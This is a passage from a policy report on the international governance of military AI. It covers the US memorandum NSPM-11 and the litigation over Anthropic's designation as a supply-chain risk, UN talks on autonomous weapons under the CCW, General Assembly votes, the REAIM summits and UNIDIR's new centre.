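Court rulings have been mixed. In August a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear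 the case, The Next Web reported, but the ruling still stood in mid-November. These cases concern how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its terms, and do not settle whether the armed forces may let AI choose whom to attack.

The dispute also affects international rules. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called the Pentagon's decision a clear sign that it was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards, and urged governments then meeting in Geneva to act. A large supplier can also spread a limit without a treaty by writing it into its contracts with many governments. NSPM-11 makes that much harder in the United States, because a supplier that cannot disable its system has few ways to enforce a limit.

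### Could the assurance standards spread?

Several experts approved of parts of NSPM-11. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed it on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Nguyen describes the approach as "assured intelligence", in which the government uses technology it did not build but creates the means to trust it. He argues that what governments and companies buy over the next three years will determine for a generation which AI firms operate at scale, and on whose terms.

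Nguyen says little about allies, but his argument suggests how the standards could reach them without governments signing an agreement. If the Pentagon required a supplier to test image recognition software against jamming, bad weather and camouflage, the supplier could then offer Britain or Japan the same version and test results without repeating the work. Allied forces that fight beside Americans would have a practical reason to accept the tests, because unreliable software in either force could lead to attacks on friendly troops.

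Allies, however, can copy the tests only if they can see them, and will want to only if they trust the testers. The memorandum allows for classified methods. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the proposed budget of its independent testing office by two-thirds. In his January strategy memo, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An ally might reasonably doubt that a department with those priorities would hold back a system that failed its tests.

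Even if the standards reached allies, they would be unlikely to reach China or Russia in the same way, because neither country's military buys from American suppliers. Both countries have their own reasons to want reliable weapons, but sharing that interest with the United States does not limit what the weapons do.

The rule against disabling systems may well spread further than the tests. It resembles Truman's claim to the continental shelf, which other governments copied because each gained from it. A government that adopts the rule gains power over its suppliers and gives up very little. But an ally that buys American AI would want protection from the US government as well as from the company, because the government can use export controls to cut off a foreign customer. If European governments demanded a guarantee that nobody in the United States could disable their systems, American officials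 would have to choose between making the sale and keeping that leverage. Even if the rule spread, it would cover only who controls military AI and would not limit how armed forces use it.

Allies could influence the rules in return. The bases and airspace that Gallego worries about belong to other countries, which can attach conditions to their use. A host government might ask for the results of American safety tests, or require a person to approve each attack launched from its territory. If several hosts made the same demand, they would create a shared rule that the Pentagon would have a strong reason to follow.

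### Did it remove guardrails that others might have copied?

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and advocacy group, takes a much harsher view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It points out that NSPM-11 contains nothing like the Framework's lists of prohibited and high-impact uses, and gives agencies little information on how to protect rights. For instance, a ban on "unlawful" surveillance adds no restrictions beyond existing law.

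EPIC also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although the Constitution also protects non-citizens in the United States. People abroad are worse off, because the accountability pillar does not protect a German or Kenyan whose messages an American agency feeds into a model. A foreign government could not protect its own people by copying this part of the text, because the protections in it come from American law.

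Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He reads the memorandum as one of two documents in which the administration moved towards greater caution, citing its testing requirements and its ban on unlawful surveillance. Klare and EPIC disagree less than they seem to, because they compare NSPM-11 with different policies. Klare compares it with Trump's earlier policy, which aimed to clear away regulation and win a race with China. EPIC compares it with Biden's Framework, which had stricter rules on testing and surveillance. NSPM-11 is more cautious than Trump's earlier policy but much less detailed than Biden's Framework.

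EPIC is therefore right that specific guardrails are gone, but the loss to other countries is harder to measure. The Framework had many exceptions and lasted only nineteen months. Other governments mainly lost a detailed text from a major military power that they could have used in negotiations. They can still copy the text, but they cannot cite American practice as evidence that the rules are workable, because the United States no longer follows them.

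### What can a memorandum promise?

Under Section 7, NSPM-11 creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. An ally, company or citizen that relied on the testing standards could not sue if the Pentagon ignored them. The next president, who takes office in January 2029, could cancel the whole document with one sentence, as Trump did with NSM-25. The policy could change much sooner, because agencies have to review their guidance every year. Annual reviews make sense for a technology that changes this quickly, but a partner that adopts the American rules one year may find them changed the next.

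Some senators want to put part of the policy into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in the autonomy directive. The committee's Republican majority accepted text that largely followed a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, according to Liang. To meet that standard under the draft, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control if it failed, and the system would have to keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

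The draft would also make the existing review of autonomous weapons a legal requirement and set up a central record of failures and near misses. It would ban using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This ban would restore part of NSM-25's nuclear rule, but not the part about critical steps that inform a president's decision. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

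The House committee's version was less demanding. Basumallik and colleagues explain that it would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, which would have to include procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack. They also note that the Senate draft does not directly address the directive's waiver for urgent military need, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text of the bill on 8 December, but Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not settled all their differences. Until a bill containing the standard becomes law, the requirement for human judgment over the use of force remains a Pentagon policy that a defense secretary can change.

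Nguyen argues that legislation would turn the administration's position into "a clear, credible commitment". In the earlier example of reciprocal restraint, the rival put the chance of American restraint at 0.54, short of the two-thirds it needed to hold back too. If a law raised the policy's chance of survival from 60 to 80 per cent, the rival's estimate would rise to 0.72, which is enough. These numbers are invented, and the example applies only where the rival would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.

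Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules could expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revisit them as the technology changes. Expiry dates would be sensible domestically but would make the rules less reassuring to other countries, because a rival would again have to guess whether they would last. Congress could avoid this by making the general duty permanent and letting only the technical requirements expire.

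A law would still leave some doubt, because foreign governments will also consider whether a president is likely to obey it. Horowitz supports legislation on human judgment, though he notes mounting concerns that parts of the administration might not feel bound by rules Congress sets.

Some policies last even though a successor can cancel them. The autonomy directive has survived three changes of president since 2012, though each new president could have withdrawn it. It probably lasted because it suited the Pentagon, which could develop autonomous weapons under it while assuring the public that senior officials would review them. NSPM-11's testing requirements could last for the same reason, since commanders want software that works. Limits that an armed force finds inconvenient are much less likely to last.

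A memorandum is most credible when it orders something that a successor cannot easily undo. President Bush's tactical nuclear initiative of 1991 had lasting effects partly because the United States destroyed warheads, and a later president would have had to build new ones. Most restraints on AI are easier to reverse, sometimes by changing a setting. But a government cannot take back information it has shared. If the Pentagon published its testing methods, gave allies its records of accidents or invited them to use the test range planned under NSPM-11, allies would keep what they learned even if the next president cancelled the memorandum.

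## What have the UN talks on autonomous weapons produced?

The UN talks on autonomous weapons have produced a working definition, a non-binding set of elements for a future agreement, and a plan to write an "instrument" by 2028, but no treaty and no promise to negotiate one. Most governments want binding rules, but the talks take place mainly in the CCW, where Russia and the United States can each block a decision.

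### Twelve years in Geneva

The CCW's member states decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and experts held their first informal meeting in 2014. A formal Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) took over in 2017.

In 2019 the member states endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should consider the risk that terrorists might acquire them. The principles prohibited nothing and did not settle how much control a person must have over an attack. At their five-yearly Review Conference in December 2021, the members failed to agree on treaty negotiations.

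Two years later the members gave the group until 2026 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The last phrase allowed governments that wanted a treaty to work on the same text as those that wanted voluntary guidelines. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, introduced a draft in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on.

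### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December draft, describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". The description still applies if a person has chosen the kind of target in advance, or if the weapon only damages objects. This would therefore cover Israel's Harpy, although its operator decides where it flies and it attacks radars.

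On the last day of talks in September 2026, in den Bosch read out how delegates should understand the final definition, according to a United Nations transcript. The definition classifies a system by what it can do, not by its purpose or main function. By this reading, a naval gun that can choose its own targets is an autonomous weapon even if its crew normally approves every shot.

He also explained that a weapon falls outside the UN definition if it attacks only a specific group of targets chosen by the people planning the attack. The Pentagon's autonomy directive makes almost the same exception, so American policy may have influenced the UN definition even though Washington opposes a treaty based on it.

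### Two tiers of rules

A definition this broad includes weapons that navies have used for decades, so a ban on everything in it would have little chance of consensus. The group instead worked on a two-tier approach that would prohibit some systems and regulate the rest.

The December draft prohibited using systems that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot otherwise comply with humanitarian law. It also prohibited using a system if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as that law requires. States were to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring systems that could not comply, except for small numbers for training and developing countermeasures.

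The second tier applied to systems that can be used lawfully. Under the draft, governments should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that the systems can be deactivated in time or can destroy themselves, and that their software cannot significantly change the mission without human intervention. The draft also recommended restricting autonomous weapons to "military objects", which seems to exclude soldiers as targets. But it did not include the outright ban on weapons that target people that the ICRC has wanted since 2021.

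Critics can fairly object that the first tier mostly forbids what is already illegal. The second tier is more useful because it lists limits to set before launch, which gives an officer much more guidance than "take precautions" does. But the draft introduced that list with "should", so a government could have ignored an item without breaking a rule.

Delegates had also argued for years over whether to require human "control", which suggests that someone can direct or stop an attack, or only human "judgment", the Pentagon's term. The December draft called for both, in a form "appropriate" to the context, and the final text keeps both terms. Italy told a preparatory meeting a week later that people could exercise control and judgment "directly or indirectly", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

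American diplomats called the passage and the definition the group's two main advances. Turkey accepted the passage on the understanding that it did not require constant direct control or create any standard beyond existing law. The wording lets each side keep its preferred term, but it does not settle whether someone must be able to intervene once an attack has begun.

### What the final text left out

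The group finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026, but its report is dated 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that Russia, the United States and some other countries had insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. They secured four main changes.

- The text no longer refers to design and development. Rules that cover only use leave a government free to build a weapon and decide later whether it can use it lawfully.
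- The text covers only humanitarian law, where earlier drafts referred to international law in general. This makes human rights law less prominent, which is what campaigners had complained about in the wider talks on military AI.
- The reference to ethical considerations is gone.
- The text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

The last change may matter most for weapons that use machine learning. In August the ICRC (2026) had told delegates that the paragraph requiring these qualities helped implement the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons. Without that paragraph, the text is less help to a government deciding whether it understands a system well enough to use it.

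Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. The United States said instead that the group had needed more time on some questions, such as when a state should review a weapon again after modifying it. France, which was open to negotiations, also listed that question among those needing more work. A shortage of time could plausibly explain the omission of technical details, but it hardly explains the deletion of a reference to ethics from the draft.

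The agreed elements are not binding. Turkey stated that even the sentences containing "must" only reflected each state's existing obligations, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a treaty. But in September 2025, 42 states called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

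The Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, had to decide what to do with the elements. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a new CCW protocol, with 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft the same year. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, noted that their proposal built on the September elements but did not specify any prohibitions. Magnus Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his reports give the most detailed public account of the talks.

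Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed a slower timetable on 23 October, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Inter Press Service that states never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and held the whole week's talks informally (*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. These states then gave up one part of the proposal after another to win over Russia and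 the United States. The table follows Løvold's account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

| When | Proposed task for 2027 and 2028 |
|---|---|
| **Before the conference** | Negotiate a protocol |
| **Friday afternoon** | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| **Friday night** | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol |
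| **Later that night** | The same, without the presumption |
| **Saturday, about 2:00** | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| **Saturday, by 3:30** | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold writes that Russia and the United States both weakened the text during the week, but names only Russia as holding out in the last hours. Its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind, and objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions" as well as "negotiate". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames both countries. The outcome was close to the American position in September, when diplomats asked for several years of further work and spoke of "the elaboration of an instrument".

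The change of verb in the CCW group's mandate probably matters less than the fact that the mandate doesn't specify a treaty. The group has to write an "instrument", which could be a protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines, and any member can block a text it dislikes. By contrast, the committee that the General Assembly set up in 2019, on Russia's initiative, had a mandate to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted one five years later.

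Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could be viewed optimistically or pessimistically, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The optimistic view has some basis, because the group's previous task was to formulate elements of an instrument, and it now has to produce the instrument itself by a fixed date, with Russia and the United States taking part.

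Campaigners compared the result with what most states had wanted and with UN Secretary-General António Guterres's call for a binding agreement by 2026. Stop Killer Robots called the new mandate "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International complained of two more years of delay. Their judgment is more convincing on substance, because the majority gave up the promise of binding rules and got no commitment from the opponents in return.

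### The votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, separately from its resolutions on military AI as a whole. Governments frustrated with the CCW wanted another place to discuss the subject. The table gives the votes in the First Committee, where all UN members can vote before the full Assembly does.

| First Committee vote | In favour | Against | Abstained | Main request |
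|---|---|---|---|---|
| **November 2023** | 164 | 5 | 8 | That the Secretary-General collect governments' views |
| **November 2024** | 161 | 3 | 13 | Consultations in New York in 2025 |
| **November 2025** | 156 | 5 | 8 | That the CCW complete the elements, with a view to future negotiations |
| **October 2026** | 163 | 5 | 9 | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument" |

The full Assembly adopted the 2023 resolution by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The equivalent vote in 2024 was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Klare in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*.

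The United States voted for the resolution in 2023 and 2024, under President Biden, and against it in 2025 and 2026, under President Trump. Russia has opposed it every year. Israel abstained in 2023 and 2024. China also abstained in both years. India voted against the first resolution in committee, as Computer Weekly reported, and abstained on the second. In October 2026 the five opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea; neither China nor India voted against.

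The resolution asked the CCW to negotiate "an instrument", which need not be binding, so the 163 governments that voted for it are not necessarily all ready for a treaty. Britain, France and Japan prefer to keep the work in the CCW, as do several governments that want faster progress.

### Three places to negotiate

Governments that want binding rules can keep working in the CCW until 2028. All the major military powers belong to it, so any rules they accepted there would cover the countries most likely to build these weapons. Panama has suggested using Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of members call a conference to consider a new protocol. At least 70 members have backed negotiations, so there may already be a majority. But members have always adopted protocols by consensus, so a veto could still block a new one at the conference.

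They could instead take the subject to the General Assembly, which can open treaty negotiations by majority vote. In 2013 the Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports, by 154 votes to 3, days after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked the text at a conference that required consensus. The objectors to a treaty on autonomous weapons would be far more powerful than those three, so the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons may be a closer comparison. 122 states adopted that treaty at a conference the Assembly had called, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

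The third possibility is to negotiate outside the UN, as states did with anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. In 1996 the CCW's members restricted landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to sign a ban by the end of 1997. They adopted the text in Oslo that September, under rules that allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote. The United States left the talks after the others refused its request for an exception for mines in Korea. The treaty opened for signature in Ottawa that December.

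Norway followed the same method with cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area. A CCW Review Conference had failed to open treaty negotiations on them in November 2006. Norway invited interested states to Oslo three months later, and 107 governments adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008. Organisers of such a process choose whom to invite and set the rules, which keeps opponents from weakening the text during negotiations, though they can still refuse to join.

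Moving the talks out of the CCW would divide the governments that want a treaty. In September 2026, South Africa called for a clear negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks, because separate forums could deepen disagreements. South Korea and India also opposed parallel processes. Rauf expects the decision to depend on whether the CCW makes meaningful progress in 2027 and 2028. If it does depend on that, Russia and the United States would have a reason to keep the talks progressing without committing themselves.

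### Would a treaty without the main producers be worth having?

Supporters can argue that a treaty affects countries that stay out of it. Banks and manufacturers may avoid a weapon that most governments have banned, and allies may refuse to let it onto their territory. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, saying the political climate had made it hard to get foreign sales approved. The United States had joined neither ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise reduce the number of buyers, and would bind countries that might otherwise acquire such weapons later. Negotiators could also restore the provisions on design and predictability that the CCW group deleted.

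The influence on outsiders has limits. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Members may also leave if they feel threatened by a neighbour that never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because of the threat from Russia. All except Finland had abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, according to a list from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. They would be unlikely to give up weapons that Russia was free to use against them.

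Autonomous weapons are also harder to stigmatise than landmines. By 1997 doctors and aid workers had documented decades of injuries to farmers and children, and many officers thought the mines had little military value. Reports linking autonomous drones to civilian deaths in Ukraine have only begun to appear, and armies increasingly value autonomy because it lets a drone keep attacking when the enemy jams its radio link.

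A treaty without Russia, China and the United States would therefore do little to restrain them in a war with one another. It could do more in other conflicts, especially if exporters such as Turkey, South Korea and Israel joined, but none of those exporters has supported moving negotiations out of the CCW. If no significant producer joined, the treaty would mainly bind countries that buy these weapons, and they could still buy drones whose autonomous functions the seller had switched off.

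## What have the summits and UN discussions on other military AI produced?

The CCW group deals with autonomous weapons, but not software that recommends a target to an officer, who then decides whether to strike. According to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), American forces used such software, the Maven Smart System, to help identify targets in Iran during the air campaign of February to April 2026.

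Two sets of meetings cover this wider field, including decision support, intelligence and command. The first is the REAIM summits, which the Netherlands began and runs with South Korea and other hosts. The second grew out of General Assembly resolutions that the same two governments sponsor. Since 2023 they have led to three summit documents, a UN report and one three-day UN meeting, but no binding rules. In October 2026 the First Committee voted for a "structured dialogue" on military AI, but does not appear to have created a working group.

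### Three summits and three documents

The Netherlands wanted REAIM to widen the discussion beyond autonomous weapons and to bring in companies and researchers as well as diplomats. The organisers did not invite Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. At the end of each summit, governments can endorse a final document.

| Summit | Document | Governments endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
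| **The Hague, February 2023** | Call to Action | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| **Seoul, September 2024** | Blueprint for Action | 63 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| **A Coruña, February 2026** | Pathways to Action | 35 at the summit, 45 by July | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Almost all the governments in The Hague endorsed the Call to Action, although Israel did not. They agreed that people must remain responsible for decisions made with military AI, and invited states to write national strategies and principles. They warned that an armed force could fall behind by adopting AI too slowly, or cause accidental harm by adopting it before testing it properly. The summit led to an independent commission of experts, which published its recommendations, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025.

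About two-thirds of the more than 90 governments that sent representatives to Seoul endorsed the Blueprint for Action. It lists 20 actions on AI's effects on international security, its responsible use, and its future governance. For example, endorsers agreed that responsibility can never pass to a machine and that AI should not help anyone acquire weapons of mass destruction. According to Just Security, China objected mainly to a passage on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. But President Xi affirmed a similar principle when he met President Biden two months later.

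The Blueprint contained little about how to carry out its 20 actions, so the organisers of the third summit, in A Coruña, planned a document on putting the principles into practice. On the final day, 35 of the 85 governments attending signed it, according to a Reuters story in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) lists human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and staff training among the document's 20 principles.

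RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, pointed out that this was the first REAIM document that neither the United States nor China had endorsed. It had 40 endorsers by late February, and the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) later grew to 45, still well below the figure for Seoul. Some American allies may have been reluctant to sign without Washington, and a text about implementation may attract fewer governments than one about general aims.

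About two-thirds of the 45 are European. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia are the only EU members missing. The first four were leaving the landmine treaty at about the same time and may have been equally wary of new commitments on AI, though Finland, which also left the treaty, endorsed the A Coruña document. Britain, France and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on the list; India and Israel are absent.

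Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries did. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, like the second version of the game described earlier, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a voluntary declaration restrains nobody. But much of what governments endorsed in A Coruña would not put a military at a disadvantage if it acted alone. A commander gains from trained operators and a proper risk assessment even if the enemy has neither. Brekelmans's description fits limits that would slow down attacks or rule out a useful system, and the main principles do neither.

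In *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, Pearson asks whether such agreements have any practical effect when the most powerful countries openly sideline them. The agreements have done little to restrain the United States or China. Their effect on other countries depends on whether endorsers change their own policies, which is hard to judge because REAIM does not require endorsers to report what they have done.

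In February, RSIS was unsure whether there would be a fourth summit, and argued that any further summit should do more than produce another document. Kenya announced in June that it would host one in Nairobi in April 2027. Only four of the 45 endorsers are African (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal), so one measure of the summit's success will be whether more African countries join. The United States could also return, since it has not rejected REAIM as it has rejected a UN role in governing AI.

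### The General Assembly asks for views

The Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the General Assembly in 2024. The First Committee approved their first resolution by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Only Russia and North Korea voted against it, and the United States, then under President Biden, voted in favour. In December the full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons.

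Only 31 member states replied, about a sixth of the UN's membership. A similar request about autonomous weapons a year earlier drew 73 replies. Bruun and colleagues take the difference as a sign that governments have better-developed positions on autonomous weapons. The Secretary-General's June 2025 report is a useful catalogue of ideas, but with so few replies it does not show what most governments think.

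Many of the governments that replied wanted rules based on how armed forces use AI rather than on the technology itself. Under that approach, an image recognition model would face strict rules when it picks out targets and lighter ones when it sorts photographs of damaged trucks. They also named 11 priorities for future talks, including shared definitions, systems that directly support combat, and data handling. Some warned that efforts outside the UN, such as REAIM and the Political Declaration, could fragment the discussion and undermine more inclusive efforts.

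António Guterres, the Secretary-General, ended the report by recommending concrete steps towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. He also encouraged neighbouring states to consider their own confidence-building measures, designed for the particular problems of AI.

The next resolution did much less than Guterres had recommended. Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry, describes the negotiations in *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Some delegations did not understand what kind of meeting the sponsors were proposing, and one idea was a series of webinars. Others wanted assurances that a meeting would have no official status and would not commit them to later positions. The sponsors settled on three days of "informal exchanges", a kind of UN meeting that is not usually televised. Governments did not have to agree on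 conclusions, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, only had to give the First Committee a factual summary.

In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia and the United States voted against even this resolution, as did Burundi, Israel and North Korea. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained, and China voted in favour.

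American diplomats had explained their vote in committee by arguing that the resolution risked starting down the "unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology, as Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Three days of unrecorded talks could not control anything, so the objection was to what might come later, and the sponsors could not have answered it by making the meeting more modest.

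### What governments proposed in June 2026

The exchanges, held in Geneva from 15 to 17 June, were the first UN-mandated meeting on military AI as a whole. They were open to companies, academics and campaigners as well as states, but the United States did not attend.

Participants discussed measures including a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and exchanges of information. They did not agree on any of these. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, according to Klare, but participants largely agreed that more talks would be useful. Song Si-Jin, a South Korean ambassador, suggested that governments use the following months to prepare options for the General Assembly in the autumn.

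Some proposals were aimed at countries that will buy military AI from abroad. In *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, a brief based on her remarks in Geneva, Arguello argues that the urgent problem for most states is how to buy and operate such systems without becoming dependent on the supplier. She wants governments to investigate a system before they sign a contract, make sure they can audit it, tell others about incidents and plan how to retire it securely. For example, a defence ministry buying targeting software might ask whether it would be allowed to inspect the records if the software mistook a bus for an army truck.

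Unlike a treaty, these measures can be adopted by a small country without waiting for the major powers. Like NSPM-11's rules on suppliers, they are meant to reduce a government's dependence on AI companies. But a small country has much less bargaining power than the Pentagon, so several buyers could ask for the same contract terms together. A UN forum would be a natural place to agree on those terms.

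Much of the meeting was about what kind of forum should come next. Most states wanted a new UN process open to every country, according to Just Security, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join and which usually meets over several years and drafts recommendations. Some supporters wanted the group to focus on a few subjects, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems.

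### What Russia and China wanted

Russia voted against the resolution that created the exchanges but attended them and submitted a working paper. It did not object to multilateral dialogue on military AI as long as it was inclusive, worked by consensus and involved all the major powers. Its delegates called REAIM "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of trying to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else. The complaint about exclusion is partly fair, since REAIM's organisers had not invited Russia. But Russia had also opposed the General Assembly's resolutions, on which every UN member could vote.

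Russia proposed moving the discussion to the UN Disarmament Commission, where all UN members can discuss disarmament and make recommendations by consensus. It said the commission could agree on practical principles for military AI. But earlier in the year, the United States had opposed putting emerging technologies on the commission's agenda, and the commission had been able to hold only informal meetings on its working methods.

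Just Security suggests that Russia may have made the proposal mischievously, expecting the United States to oppose it. That is plausible, because Russia could appear constructive while the United States took the blame for blocking the talks. But according to Small Wars Journal, some delegations had already suggested using existing UN bodies, particularly the commission, during the negotiations of autumn 2025.

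China supported a new UN process and used the American absence to accuse Washington of weak oversight of its AI companies. The UN is the broadest forum, and China has supported it while declining to endorse the two most recent REAIM documents. Supporting the UN talks has so far required little of China, because they have not produced a text that would restrict its forces. Just Security expects China to be cautious about any process that moves quickly towards such restrictions.

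### The vote of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved the third Dutch and South Korean resolution with 171 votes in favour, five more than a year earlier. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on the South Korean government's website, reports that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. It then had to go to the full General Assembly, which usually follows the committee's vote.

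A structured dialogue goes further than the three days of exchanges in June, but probably not as far as the working group that many states had wanted. The size of that gap depends on how long the dialogue lasts and whether it has to produce recommendations. If governments only restate their positions, the dialogue will add little to the Secretary-General's report. It would be more useful if they compared how they test decision-support software, or what an officer must check before accepting a machine's recommendation.

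The sponsors had a reason not to ask for more. The committee voted more than two weeks before the CCW's Review Conference, when nobody knew whether the CCW's group on autonomous weapons would continue. A large new working group might have competed with that group for diplomats' time, or given opponents an excuse to close it. The Review Conference then extended the CCW talks to 2028, so the two efforts will run at the same time.

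### The UNIDIR centre

Some of the practical work may happen at a research institute instead of in a negotiation. On 17 June, the last day of the exchanges, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) launched a permanent Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva. The institute had already led sessions at the A Coruña summit on putting principles into practice, according to UNIDIR (2026).

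The centre has received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). It is one of the few efforts on military AI that all five support in any form. The American contribution is consistent with the country's votes against UN talks and its opposition to UN governance of AI, because a research centre cannot adopt rules. For the same reason, the funding does not show that the five agree on what the rules should be.

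In October UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, announced three projects. The first is a forum for people from every relevant sector, though he was vague about what it would do. The second deals with armed groups, which already use AI to plan and carry out operations. The third is a set of "practical, voluntary guidelines" for companies, based on international law and human rights. UNIDIR planned to consult defence firms, software developers, subcontractors and investors on the guidelines.

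The guidelines could fill a gap in the June exchanges, where delegates hardly discussed companies, as Joris and colleagues complained. Geiss argued that design choices determine whether military AI is reliable, predictable and able to operate within the law. A company can follow guidelines on testing or documentation without waiting for its government to agree to a treaty, but it would have more difficulty with a guideline that conflicted with its contracts. If UNIDIR advised suppliers to keep the power to suspend a system that forces were using unlawfully, a company selling to the Pentagon could not comply, because NSPM-11 forbids suppliers from keeping that power over systems American forces depend on.

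### One forum or several?

A single UN forum would be easier for small countries to attend. Many governments have only a few diplomats to cover every disarmament subject, and the UN has recently also held separate working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space. A government that has too few diplomats to attend the CCW, a REAIM summit and a UN dialogue has less influence on all three. A UN forum would also be open to every country, whereas the CCW has only 128 members and REAIM leaves out Russia.

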